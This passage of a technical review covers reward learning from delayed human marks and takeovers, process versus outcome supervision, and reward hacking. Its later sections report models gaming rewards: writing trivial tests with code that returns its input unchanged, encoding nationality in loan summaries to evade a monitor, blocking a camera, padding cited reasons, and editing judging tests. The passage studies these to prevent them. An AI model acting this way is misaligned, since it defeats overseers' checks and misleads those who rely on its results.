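This tolerance applies to the size of the rise in utility more than to its position. If every mark is three points late, the comparisons agree perfectly with a utility that rises three points late, so the network learns that utility. Without discounting, the episode's total reward stays the same, but with the team's discount factor of 0.96, the late rise counts for about 88% as much as one at the right time. If the offsets vary from mark to mark, the rise spreads over several steps.

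Varying offsets do more harm when two events are close together, because they can reverse the order of the marks, which a constant offset can't do. Suppose the cup slips at step 15 and the robot recovers it at step 17. If the negative mark is four steps late and the positive mark is one step late, they land at steps 19 and 18. The utility then rises just after the recovery and falls one step later, when the cup is safe.

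A designer can also avoid the averaging problem by training the policy directly on the marks, without a reward model. E-COACH, an algorithm by Shah and colleagues, applies each mark to every action so far in the episode. Their convergence proofs assume that the mark belongs to the current action, but the algorithm still applies a late mark to the hasty action. It also applies the mark to the actions in between, which adds noise. This noise averages out over many episodes because the mark doesn't depend on what the robot chose at those later steps. However, a person has to keep marking for as long as the policy learns.

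### Which offsets can data correct?

A constant offset is the easiest to correct. The designer can try to predict the marks from what happened zero, one, two or more steps earlier, and keep the delay that gives the best predictions. In the hasty example, 80% of the marks at B are penalties and 20% are blanks, so a model can't predict them exactly from the current state alone, but it can predict every mark from what happened one step earlier.

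Without some variety in the data, different explanations can predict the marks equally well. If a loose grip always leads to a slip three steps later and nothing else causes slips, then "five steps after a loose grip" and "two steps after a slip" predict the same marks. The designer's choice between them makes little difference for policies like the ones in the recordings, but it matters when a new policy breaks the connection, for example by tightening its grip before the object slips.

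If the offset is random but its distribution doesn't depend on the situation, the designer can build the distribution into the training. Poole and Lee describe two ways to do this in the TAMER family. The original TAMER predicts each mark as a weighted sum of the rewards of recent steps, with the weights given by the delay distribution. This matches how such marks arise, so it can recover the true rewards if the distribution is right and the data are varied. Deep TAMER instead compares the mark with the prediction for each recent step separately and weights the errors, so the reward learned for each step is an average of the marks that follow it.

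Suppose the correct reward is −1 at step 12 and 0 at the neighbouring steps, and a mark is equally likely to be on time or one step late.

| Method | Step 11 | Step 12 | Step 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of predictions | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted errors | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The weighted errors spread the penalty in both directions, so the step before the mistake gets a quarter of it, even though nothing went wrong there. The weighted sum assigns the whole penalty to the correct step, but it can't recover patterns that the delay has erased. If the true rewards alternated between 1 and −1, the same delay would make the average mark 0 at every step, as it would be for a person with no opinion.

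Offsets that depend on the situation are the hardest to correct. Suppose a person marks a loose grip one step late when it is visible and five steps late when a shelf hides it. If both cases are equally common, the average delay is three steps. Moving every mark three steps earlier leaves the marks for hidden grips two steps late and puts the marks for visible grips two steps early, possibly before the robot has chosen how to grip. Leaving the marks alone is better for a learner with a memory, but at a discount factor of 0.95 the penalty for a hidden loose grip is then 19% smaller than for a visible one.

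The marks alone often can't show that the delay varies in this way, because a person who reacts late to hidden grips and a person who cares less about them can leave similar marks. *CleanRM* (2026) raises the same difficulty for wrong labels in general. Most methods for correcting noisy feedback assume one error rate for all examples, but unclear cases are mislabelled more often than clear ones. The paper proposes adding a few labels known to be right. For offsets, these could be episodes in which the designer knows when the error happened, for example because someone planted it.

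A few such episodes are enough to measure a constant delay. If the delay depends on the situation, the designer needs episodes from each kind of situation, including grips behind the shelf. The measurement can also go out of date, because supervisors who come to trust a policy wait longer to step in.

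## How much damage do late marks do in experiments, and what corrects it?

In experiments, the losses from late marks have ranged from a fifth of a learner's reward to nearly all of its success. The damage tends to be smaller when the learner has another source of information about the task, such as an ordinary reward or a starting policy that already works fairly well.

### Spreading a signal over recent steps

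The oldest correction is TAMER's, which spreads each button press over several recent steps. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the reaction delay as random, with a probability density $f$. If a step began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, the step's share of the credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

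which is the probability that the person was reacting to that step.

One of Knox and Stone's tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to reach the top. Each step lasts about 150 milliseconds, too short for anyone to judge individually. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds and that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds is equally likely, so $f$ is 2.5 per second in that range. If a press arrives just as a step ends, the shares are as follows.

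| Time before the press | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s range | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 25% |
| 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 37.5% |
| 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 37.5% |

The model predicts the value of a press as a weighted sum of its estimates for the individual steps. If its current estimates for the last three rows are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, it predicts 0.05 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.2. If the press is worth 1, the error is 0.8, and training adjusts the estimates for the three steps in proportion to their shares.

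Nineteen people trained cars this way. For the first five episodes, their cars did better than those trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even when Knox and Stone tuned it for the task. After that, the best-tuned version did about as well. Knox and Stone didn't train any cars without the weighting, so the results show that the method works but not how much the weighting helps.

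*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) uses the same integral with a much wider range of delays, 0.2 to 4 seconds. If people respond within 0.6 seconds, about 90% of the weight falls on steps they weren't judging. The method can still work, probably because a harmless step receives both praise and blame over time. After 15 minutes of feedback, agents often played the Atari game Bowling better than the people who had trained them.

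Knox and Stone expected trouble when the trainer can't judge behaviour soon after it happens, either because the behaviour is hidden or because its results come later. Both reasons apply to the loose grip on the cup.

### When feedback arrives a step late

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) compared learners with and without delayed feedback. A program simulated the human observer, giving an agent in an 8-by-8 maze +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. In the delayed version, 30% of the feedback arrived immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. The agent also received an ordinary reward for reaching the goal.

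Adding immediate feedback to the ordinary reward made the agent learn faster than it did with the ordinary reward alone. This advantage disappeared when the feedback was late by an average of only 0.8 steps.

A delay this short can do so much harm because opposite actions often follow each other in a maze. Suppose the agent alternates between a step towards the goal and a step away. Feedback that is one step late then lands on the opposite action. A step towards the goal gets −1 60% of the time and +1 the other 40%, an average of −0.2. A step away averages +0.2, so the feedback rewards the agent for moving away from the goal.

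Arakawa and colleagues' method, DQN-TAMER, did best in the delayed maze. It trains one network on the ordinary reward and another to predict the human feedback, then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two networks' outputs. Each piece of feedback trains the second network on several recent steps. The method did best even though it was built on the incorrect assumption that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, so a designer may not need to know the exact delay distribution.

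The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of spreading the feedback, because DQN-TAMER also keeps the feedback separate from the ordinary reward and gradually reduces the feedback's weight to zero. Any errors in the feedback therefore eventually stop mattering. Deep TAMER spreads feedback in the same way but has no ordinary reward, and it did particularly badly when feedback was infrequent.

Another option is to shorten the delay. Poole and Lee review systems that read a watching person's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. When someone sees an error, the signal typically has a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. Reading this signal would avoid the time it takes to decide and press a button. The signal is weak, though, and the clear example in their review is an average over 185 trials. It also can't reveal errors the person doesn't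 notice.

### Asking the supervisor how bad things had become

The delay of a takeover also depends on how much error the supervisor tolerates, so Zhu and colleagues ask about this tolerance directly. After a takeover, the expert rates the situation on a four-point scale:

- 1 for a minor mistake
- 2 for a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps
- 3 for a critical state that needs immediate action
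- 4 for a takeover that came too late to prevent the crash.

The expert can give the ratings after all the driving is over. Rating how bad the situation had become is probably easier than judging a delay in seconds.

Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses the ratings to compare short segments of driving. If an expert with tolerance 3 took over at the end of segment A, the segment's cost exceeded 3. If an expert with tolerance 1 left segment B alone, its cost was at most 1, so A is worse. If the tolerances are swapped, A's cost exceeded 1 and B's was at most 3, so either could be worse and the method skips the pair. A network learns a cost for each step from the remaining pairs, using the usual preference formula. The policy then learns to copy the expert's actions and to keep the cost low everywhere else.

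Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI in three driving simulations with human experts. They compared it with HG-DAgger, Spencer and colleagues' window method, and preference learning, which used at least as many human comparisons as there were takeovers. The table counts leaving the road and driving on the wrong side as crashes.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: crashes | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: crashes | Intersection: completed | Intersection: crashes |
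|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| Spencer and colleagues | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Preference learning | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

LfDI had the fewest crashes on all three tasks, but its lead was large only on the highway, where it learned from over 2,200 takeovers. At the intersection, its lead was about one standard deviation, and it completed no more turns than HG-DAgger. Other cars there often crashed and blocked the road, which limited how many turns any method could complete.

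Spencer and colleagues' method drove fastest on the highway but crashed every time. Zhu and colleagues had first tried labelling the 5 or 30 steps before each takeover as bad. Because the short window left many bad steps labelled as good and the long one labelled many good steps as bad, they instead labelled only the steps outside the 30-step window as good. They think the learned cost was still too optimistic.

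Part of LfDI's lead on the highway comes from extra drives in which Zhu and colleagues let the policy run unsupervised and gave every crash a rating of 4. Without these drives, LfDI crashed 50% of the time, still far below HG-DAgger's 85%. Replacing the experts' ratings with the tolerance they had been asked to aim for raised the crash rate from 34% to 58%. The ratings are therefore useful, but they don't have to be exact.

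The comparisons also had to be combined with a second training signal. Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the experts' actions and trained the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. Without this signal, 99% of highway drives ended in a crash, compared with 84% when the noise signal was used without the comparisons.

Their cleanest measurement of the damage comes from a simulated humanoid that was too difficult for people to control, so a trained policy replaced the expert and a formula determined when it intervened. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data with different average delays.

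| Delay of the takeovers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Medium | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

The high delay reduced the reward by 20% and roughly tripled the number of early terminations. With the high-delay data, LfDI reached 3,863, about 60% of the way back to the low-delay result, and preference learning reached 3,739. Prompt takeovers did better than either correction. The standard deviations were around 300, so it is uncertain here whether LfDI is better than preference learning.

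### Staying close to a policy that already works

Pronovost and colleagues don't try to work out how late a takeover was. In their method, RIFT, the supervisor can only press an emergency stop, which ends the episode. The policy also pays a small penalty for departing from the policy it started with, $\pi_0$. At each step it therefore receives

$$r_t - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big),$$

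where $r_t$ is −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones. Setting $\omega$ to zero gives *RLIF*, which learns only to avoid the stops.

They tested both on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently, with $\omega = 0.001$ for RIFT. A trained policy acted as the supervisor and stopped the spacecraft a fixed number of steps after it met the stopping condition, or on the last step if the episode ended first. The table shows how often the spacecraft landed successfully, with 95% confidence intervals for RLIF.

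| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% ± 16 | 99% |
| 4 | 46% ± 21 | 99% |
| 8 | 27% ± 25 | 100% |
| 12 | 44% ± 19 | 99% |
| 16 | 39% ± 20 | 99% |
| 20 | 35% ± 27 | 99% |
| 32 | 1% ± 2 | 99% |
| 64 | 2% ± 3 | 99% |

RLIF almost never landed with a 32-step delay, but the intervals are too wide to show whether a 20-step delay is worse for it than a 4-step delay. RIFT's results didn't change. Late stops give less guidance on how to fly, but the starting policy can supply the rest, so the unchanged results don't mean that RIFT found the right step to blame.

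In another experiment that supports this explanation, Pronovost and colleagues trained a starting policy only to avoid stops, so it contained no other information about landing. This policy succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved it. RIFT can therefore tolerate late marks only if the starting policy contains useful information about the task.

Pronovost and colleagues also added false and missed stops, and the next table gives some of their results. The probability of a false stop is for a whole episode as long as a successful one, while the probability of a missed stop is for each step that should get one.

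| Probability | False stops: RLIF | False stops: RIFT | Missed stops: RLIF | Missed stops: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 97% | 58% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 92% | 31% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 85% | 53% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 61% | 20% | 95% |

False stops did more damage to RIFT than missed stops. A false stop penalises a harmless step and ends the episode, so the policy can't learn from the steps that would have followed. A missed stop mainly weakens the signal. If the supervisor misses 80% of the steps that deserve a stop, the average penalty at such a step falls from 1 to 0.2, but it still applies only to bad steps.

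Missed stops can also act as random delays. If the spacecraft keeps meeting the condition for a stop and the supervisor misses it 98% of the time, the stop comes 49 steps late on average. With that miss rate, RLIF still landed successfully 34% of the time (confidence interval ±22 points), compared with 1% for a fixed delay of 32 steps. The difference is clear despite the wide interval. This is probably because a stop after several misses still falls on a bad step, whereas a stop after a fixed delay can fall on a harmless one.

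These supervisors were all programs with consistent standards. A person might stop the spacecraft early when it looks dangerous and late when it looks safe, and neither the fixed delays nor the random noise covers that case.

### Where the blame should end

In a takeover, the moment when blame stops can matter as much as the moment when it starts. *ROVE* (2026) describes a system from the company XPENG in which people wearing motion-capture equipment take control of a humanoid robot. The operator's pose rarely matches the robot's at takeover, and even skilled operators may hesitate, pull the hand back or adjust for a while before they make progress. HG-DAgger copied everything they did, and the resulting policy was hesitant and did worse than the one trained on demonstrations alone.

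ROVE divides an episode with a takeover into the robot's attempt, the operator's adjustment and the recovery. It subtracts 1 point for each step and 500 points at the end of the adjustment. A value network learns to predict the total from each state onwards, and changes in this prediction determine which actions the policy should favour.

On a task in which the robot erased handwriting from a whiteboard, moving the penalty appeared to matter. Each setting had 20 trials.

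| How far ahead the value network looks | Position of the penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 steps | End of the adjustment | 80% |
| 50 steps | End of the adjustment | 65% |
| 50 steps | Start of the takeover | 50% |

The first two rows differ only in the horizon, so moving the penalty accounts for 15 of the 30 points. Those 15 points are a difference of three trials out of 20, which could easily be chance.

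*ROVE* argues that placing the penalty too early is riskier than placing it too late. Suppose the operator takes over at step 100, adjusts until step 130 and finishes the task at step 200. With the penalty at step 130, the state at step 110 has a value of about −590. With the penalty at step 100, the penalty comes before that state, so the state's value rises to −90 and the operator's fumbling looks like part of a good recovery.

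The training method makes this worse because, by design, it favours the better outcomes in the data. Just after the takeover, the robot is in much the same position as when it fails without help. If some examples from this position have a value of −90 and others a value near −500, the network's estimate shifts towards −90. This weakens the policy's incentive to avoid that position.

If the penalty instead falls ten steps too late, at step 140, the first ten steps of the recovery look bad, but the remaining 60 still provide clean examples. The system loses some useful data without learning that fumbling is good. This argument is convincing for ROVE's way of labelling, but the experiment didn't include a late penalty, so the difference between early and late penalties remains untested.

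### Late labels in written solutions

Because automatic first-error labels tend to be slightly late, *SCAN* softens the labels near the detected error instead of treating them as certain. A designer can also build the delay into the training objective. If $p(d)$ is the probability that a label is $d$ steps late, then

$$P(\text{label at } m) = \sum_d p(d)\, P(\text{first error at } m-d).$$

Suppose again that the first error is at step 6 but 40% of labels name step 7. The designer softens each label by giving the step before the labelled one a target of 0.6 instead of 1, because there is a 40% chance that the error is at that step. With unlimited data, the ideal scores are as follows.

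| Training | Step 5, correct | Step 6, the error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels at face value | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Softened labels | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Delay built into the objective | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Softening lowers the score of the wrong step but also lowers the score of the correct step before it. Building in the delay recovers both scores exactly, but only if $p(d)$ is right and is the same for every kind of error. This calculation shows what the corrections can do in an ideal case and doesn't test how well they work on real solutions.

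Xie and colleagues got a large gain from cleaning up rollout labels, but those labels contained several kinds of mistake, so the gain doesn't measure the damage from lateness alone. To measure that, a researcher would take accurate first-error labels, move them later by one, two or more steps, and train a reward model on each version.

### What each correction needs

The corrections differ mainly in the extra information they require.

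| Correction | Information it needs | If that information is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Delay weighting, Knox and Stone | Distribution of reaction delays | A moderately wrong distribution still worked in the maze of Arakawa and colleagues, with help from an ordinary reward |
| LfDI, Zhu and colleagues | Supervisor's own rating of each takeover | Highway crashes rose from 34% to 58% |
| RIFT, Pronovost and colleagues | Starting policy with useful knowledge of the task | Almost no improvement on the starting policy |
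| Stage labels, *ROVE* | A second pass over the recording to find where recovery begins | Success fell from 65% to 50%, in 20 trials each |

Delay weighting takes the least effort because a designer can measure reaction times once and reuse them. It suits button presses about visible events. Ratings are better for takeovers, where the delay changes with the supervisor's attention and trust, but someone has to give a rating for each takeover. A good starting policy needs no further work from the supervisor, but it isn't available for a task the robot can't yet do at all. A second pass takes the most time per episode.

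In the cup episode, delay weighting can correct for the two steps of reaction time and move the blame back to the slip at step 15. It can't move the blame back to the loose grip at step 12 unless the delay distribution also includes the time the error was hidden.

LfDI's network can learn indirectly to give a loose grip a high cost, if segments with a loose grip tend to end in a takeover and segments with a firm one don't. RIFT can learn to grip firmly through reinforcement learning, because with $\omega = 0.001$ the penalty for departing from its starting policy is small. If that policy gripped firmly half the time, always gripping firmly would add a penalty of about 0.0007 at that step, far less than the penalty for a stop. Both methods need many episodes to link the grip to what happens later. If the cup has slipped only once, someone has to go back through the recording to find step 12.

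## Which reward hacking do localised marks prevent?

Localised marks can prevent reward hacking in which a policy gets a good-looking result by a route that people don't want. The argument for this has four premises:

1. An outcome reward is the same for every route to a result that looks good.
2. People don't want some of these routes, such as wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer.
3. The annotator sees the bad step and marks it.
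4. The mark costs the policy more than it gains from the bad step.

If all four are true, a policy trained on the marks earns more by taking a good route than a bad one.

Suppose the robot carrying a full cup over an open laptop gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and loses 0.01 for each step, and going around the laptop takes ten extra steps. The route over the laptop then scores 0.1 higher. A mark worth −0.5 reverses this, and the robot learns to go around, but a mark worth −0.05 is too small to do so, even though the annotator saw the problem and marked the right step.

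Some rewards built from marks can't remove a hack like this. The progress reward of Nie and colleagues doesn't change which policy is best, so errors in the marks can't change it either, but any hack that the task reward already favours remains. If the progress estimate falls while the cup is above the laptop, it rises again by delivery, and the robot loses nothing overall. To remove the hack, the penalty has to remain in the episode's total, or the learner has to ignore that total.

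### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) were the first to measure this kind of hacking directly in language models, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems in two ways. With outcome feedback, the model wrote its own solutions and learned from those with the correct final answer. With process feedback, it learned to imitate worked solutions written by people.

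They measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Among solutions with a correct answer, the reasoning error is the share in which human raters found a wrong step. The model wrote 96 solutions for each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model helped choose one.

| Training of the model | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
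|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process feedback | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome feedback | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process feedback | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process feedback | Reward model trained on first-error labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With a majority vote, the two kinds of feedback differed by about one point in final-answer error and by more than eight in reasoning error. The gap was larger in reasoning because outcome feedback kept every solution with the right answer, including those that reached it by accident. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found six a day, then doubled this on the grounds that "there are 2 days in a day". The answer,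 12, is right, so training on final answers would reinforce this faulty reasoning.

The size of the difference is uncertain because raters often disagreed. If a solution counts as wrong only when both raters found an error, the reasoning error under a majority vote is 7.9% for outcome feedback and 4.8% for process feedback. If one rater finding an error is enough, the figures are 31.7% and 18.0%.

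Human marks explain little of the improvement, most of which came from imitating human solutions and using a reward model. Only the last row of the table uses marks. For that result, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Training the reward model on these labels instead of final answers lowered the reasoning error from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the uncertainty. The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer.

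They warned that this might not hold in other domains, since a wrong step in mathematics seldom leads to the right answer. It doesn't always hold in mathematics either. The model that Zhang and colleagues tested with labels derived from final answers missed nearly all the errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

Annotators also have more trouble finding errors in solutions with correct answers, where marks are most needed. In the training data, which came from problems the model usually got wrong, annotators agreed on the first wrong step with a kappa of 0.915. When they judged whether solutions with a correct answer contained any error, kappa was only 0.34. Part of this drop is statistical, because errors were so rare in these solutions that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement. The annotators agreed 87% of the time. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong answer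 usually comes from a clear mistake, while an error behind a right answer can be subtle.

### Do step rewards resist hacking better than outcome rewards?

Lightman and colleagues found that step labels also improved final answers on harder problems. After that result, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* raised the hope that a method could be "both more performant and more aligned than outcome supervision". Later authors are more cautious. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards based on verified answers as the most resistant to hacking, and finds process reward models more prone to favouring long solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues write that researchers generally consider hacking inevitable when a policy trains only on a process reward model's scores.

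These views are compatible with the findings of Uesato and colleagues because the two concern different hacks. A reliable answer checker prevents a policy from earning reward with a wrong answer, but it doesn't check the reasoning. A process reward model scores the reasoning, but it is a learned network whose errors a policy may be able to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore tries to add step scores to an outcome reward without losing the reliability of the answer check.

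Labels on the bad act itself also have the advantage of covering hacks that fail. *hacktrace* (2026) evaluates detectors of reward hacking on programming problems in which a model can edit the tests that judge its code. Some detectors learned from labels for successful hacks, and others from labels for attempts. The score below is the chance that a detector ranks a real case above a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

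| Labels used to train the detector | Detecting successful hacks | Detecting attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the hack | 0.882–0.987 | 0.133–0.650 |
| The act itself | Lower than with success labels for most detectors | 0.962–0.998 |

Successful hacks were rare, with 333 examples from 20 problems, compared with 2,478 attempts from 155. Scarce data doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the gap remained when the training examples covered the problems equally. Detecting attempts is useful because a policy that tries to hack and fails may succeed after more training. These scores measure only detection, and a policy trained against such a detector might learn to evade it.

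### Testing rewards against an exact standard

In most experiments nobody knows the true reward for each response, so researchers have to infer hacking from later tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute the true reward. A set of rules allows or blocks requests from software agents, based on ten features such as the tool, the agent's role and the target domain. A language model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

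There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can go through all of them and list every minimal set of features that forces the decision, whatever the other features are. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to at least one of these sets. Recall $R$ is the share of a minimal set that the explanation covers, using the set it covers best. The exact reward is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

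minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Suppose three features force a decision. An explanation scores 1 if it cites exactly those three. If it also cites five irrelevant features, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 0.731 on rule sets held out from training. They then trained it for 150 steps on different rewards and computed the true score on 96 held-out cases.

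| Reward used in training | Final score under that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward, average of two runs | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Outcome only: is the decision right? | 1.000, during training | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features force the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall without precision | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The outcome reward failed mainly because it gave the model almost nothing to learn from. The training method compares several explanations of the same decision and favours those with above-average reward. Nearly all the explanations stated the right decision and got the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The fall from 0.731 to 0.714 is too small to distinguish from chance.

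The sufficiency reward led to reward hacking. The model learned to pad its explanations with extra features, because citing more features made it easier to force the decision and carried no penalty. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. The explanations used fewer words, so a length penalty would not have caught the padding. The recall-only reward produced the same behaviour.

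These results show that replacing an outcome reward with a process reward isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. An annotator who objects to every irrelevant reason gives feedback like the exact reward, while one who only checks that nothing is missing gives feedback like the sufficiency reward. Similarly, counting the neutral lines in PRM800K as good removes some protection against padding.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict before training which rewards were dangerous. They measured how often each reward ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. At the same rate of ranking errors, rewards that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. A language model used as a judge ranked explanations accurately enough to do no measurable harm, and the final true score was 0.865.

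The sufficiency reward also did worse than the exact reward in all ten replication runs with other models and software, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

When tested on real access policies, the model trained on the sufficiency reward still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest $F_1$ score because broad citation happens to score well on those policies. So even an exact score can fail to reveal padding if nobody checks precision separately.

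The experiment is good evidence that a precise reward for reasons can prevent a hack that a looser one encourages. It is only indirect evidence about localised marks, because it scored the reasons cited in an explanation rather than moments in time. It also used a program for all the marking and trained no model with more than 4 billion parameters.

### Penalties that a policy can trade away

Even a correct mark may not prevent a hack if the expected later reward outweighs it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study what they call multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps in combination. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it trains the policy to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the reward expected afterwards.

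MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the policy to choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. Rewards from later steps don't enter the formula. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

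One of their tests is a small grid in which an agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, because people want only one box there. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Suppose the overseer doesn't recognise this trick and gives blocking the camera an approval of 0, while a push towards the hole gets 0.1.

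| First move | Approval | Points from later steps | Total for ordinary training | Total for MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box towards the hole | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Block the camera | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ordinary training leads the agent to block the camera. Marking that move as bad would prevent this only if the penalty were greater than 0.9. MONA instead leads the agent to push a box towards the hole, as long as the overseer prefers that move, even if the overseer hasn't noticed anything wrong with blocking the camera.

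Uesato and colleagues had already trained one of their models in a similar way. At each step of a solution, they generated 96 candidates, kept the one the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there. They argued that judging actions individually removes the model's incentive to tamper with later feedback, for example by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

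### What MONA prevented in experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on two tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting later rewards influence earlier steps.

In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

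In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality, but nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision in the data. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones with the same finances, and the monitor almost never flagged them. A decision based only on finances could be right 70% of the time, and MONA reached about that accuracy without using nationality.

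An annotator could read every step here and still miss the bad one, because each summary looks reasonable by itself. Marking single summaries more carefully might not help, since the bias shows only when someone compares applicants.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for the camera task from the data released with the original work. The agent hacked the task in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it.

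The three main tasks in the MONA paper were designed to make hacking possible, and the language tasks had only two steps. In a fourth task, two agents could collude in auctions by taking turns to win at very low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried colluding but settled on honest bidding, so MONA had no stable hack to prevent.

### Approval that depends on the outcome

MONA stops working if the outcome determines the approval. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The model again learned to reveal nationality through the summary's tone, because doing so led the frozen copy to the rewarded decision.

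This rules out using rollouts to label steps for MONA, although they can be a good way to assign credit. It also affects people who mark recordings. A reviewer who rewinds from a slipping cup to the loose grip can place the mark more accurately, but the outcome then influences the mark. This does no harm if the reviewer would have objected to the grip anyway, but if the reviewer approves whatever led to a good-looking result, the agent again has an incentive to produce such results by any means. *MONA three month later*, an update on the method, similarly warns against letting a person watch an accurate simulation of the future and rate how it ends.

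### What MONA costs

A policy trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained normally. It loses some reward by avoiding hacks and some by giving up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

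The loss can affect simple tasks too. If the overseer marks putting the cup down at a closed door as a setback, a robot trained with MONA will learn to wait there, as it would with TAMER. The marks have to reflect each action's future benefit, so an annotator who reacts only to what happens at each moment is a poor overseer for MONA.

Good approval can keep MONA from losing performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the expected future reward under that policy. If the approval instead assumes that an expert will take over after the next action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the camera task with noisy approval, the agent had to consider more future steps to complete the task reliably, but this made hacking more likely.

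Nobody has yet shown that approval learned from examples is good enough. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with simple classifiers. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that rarely completes anything has little opportunity to hack. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. A chatbot can win approval with a single flattering reply. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough.

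### A comparison at equal labelling time

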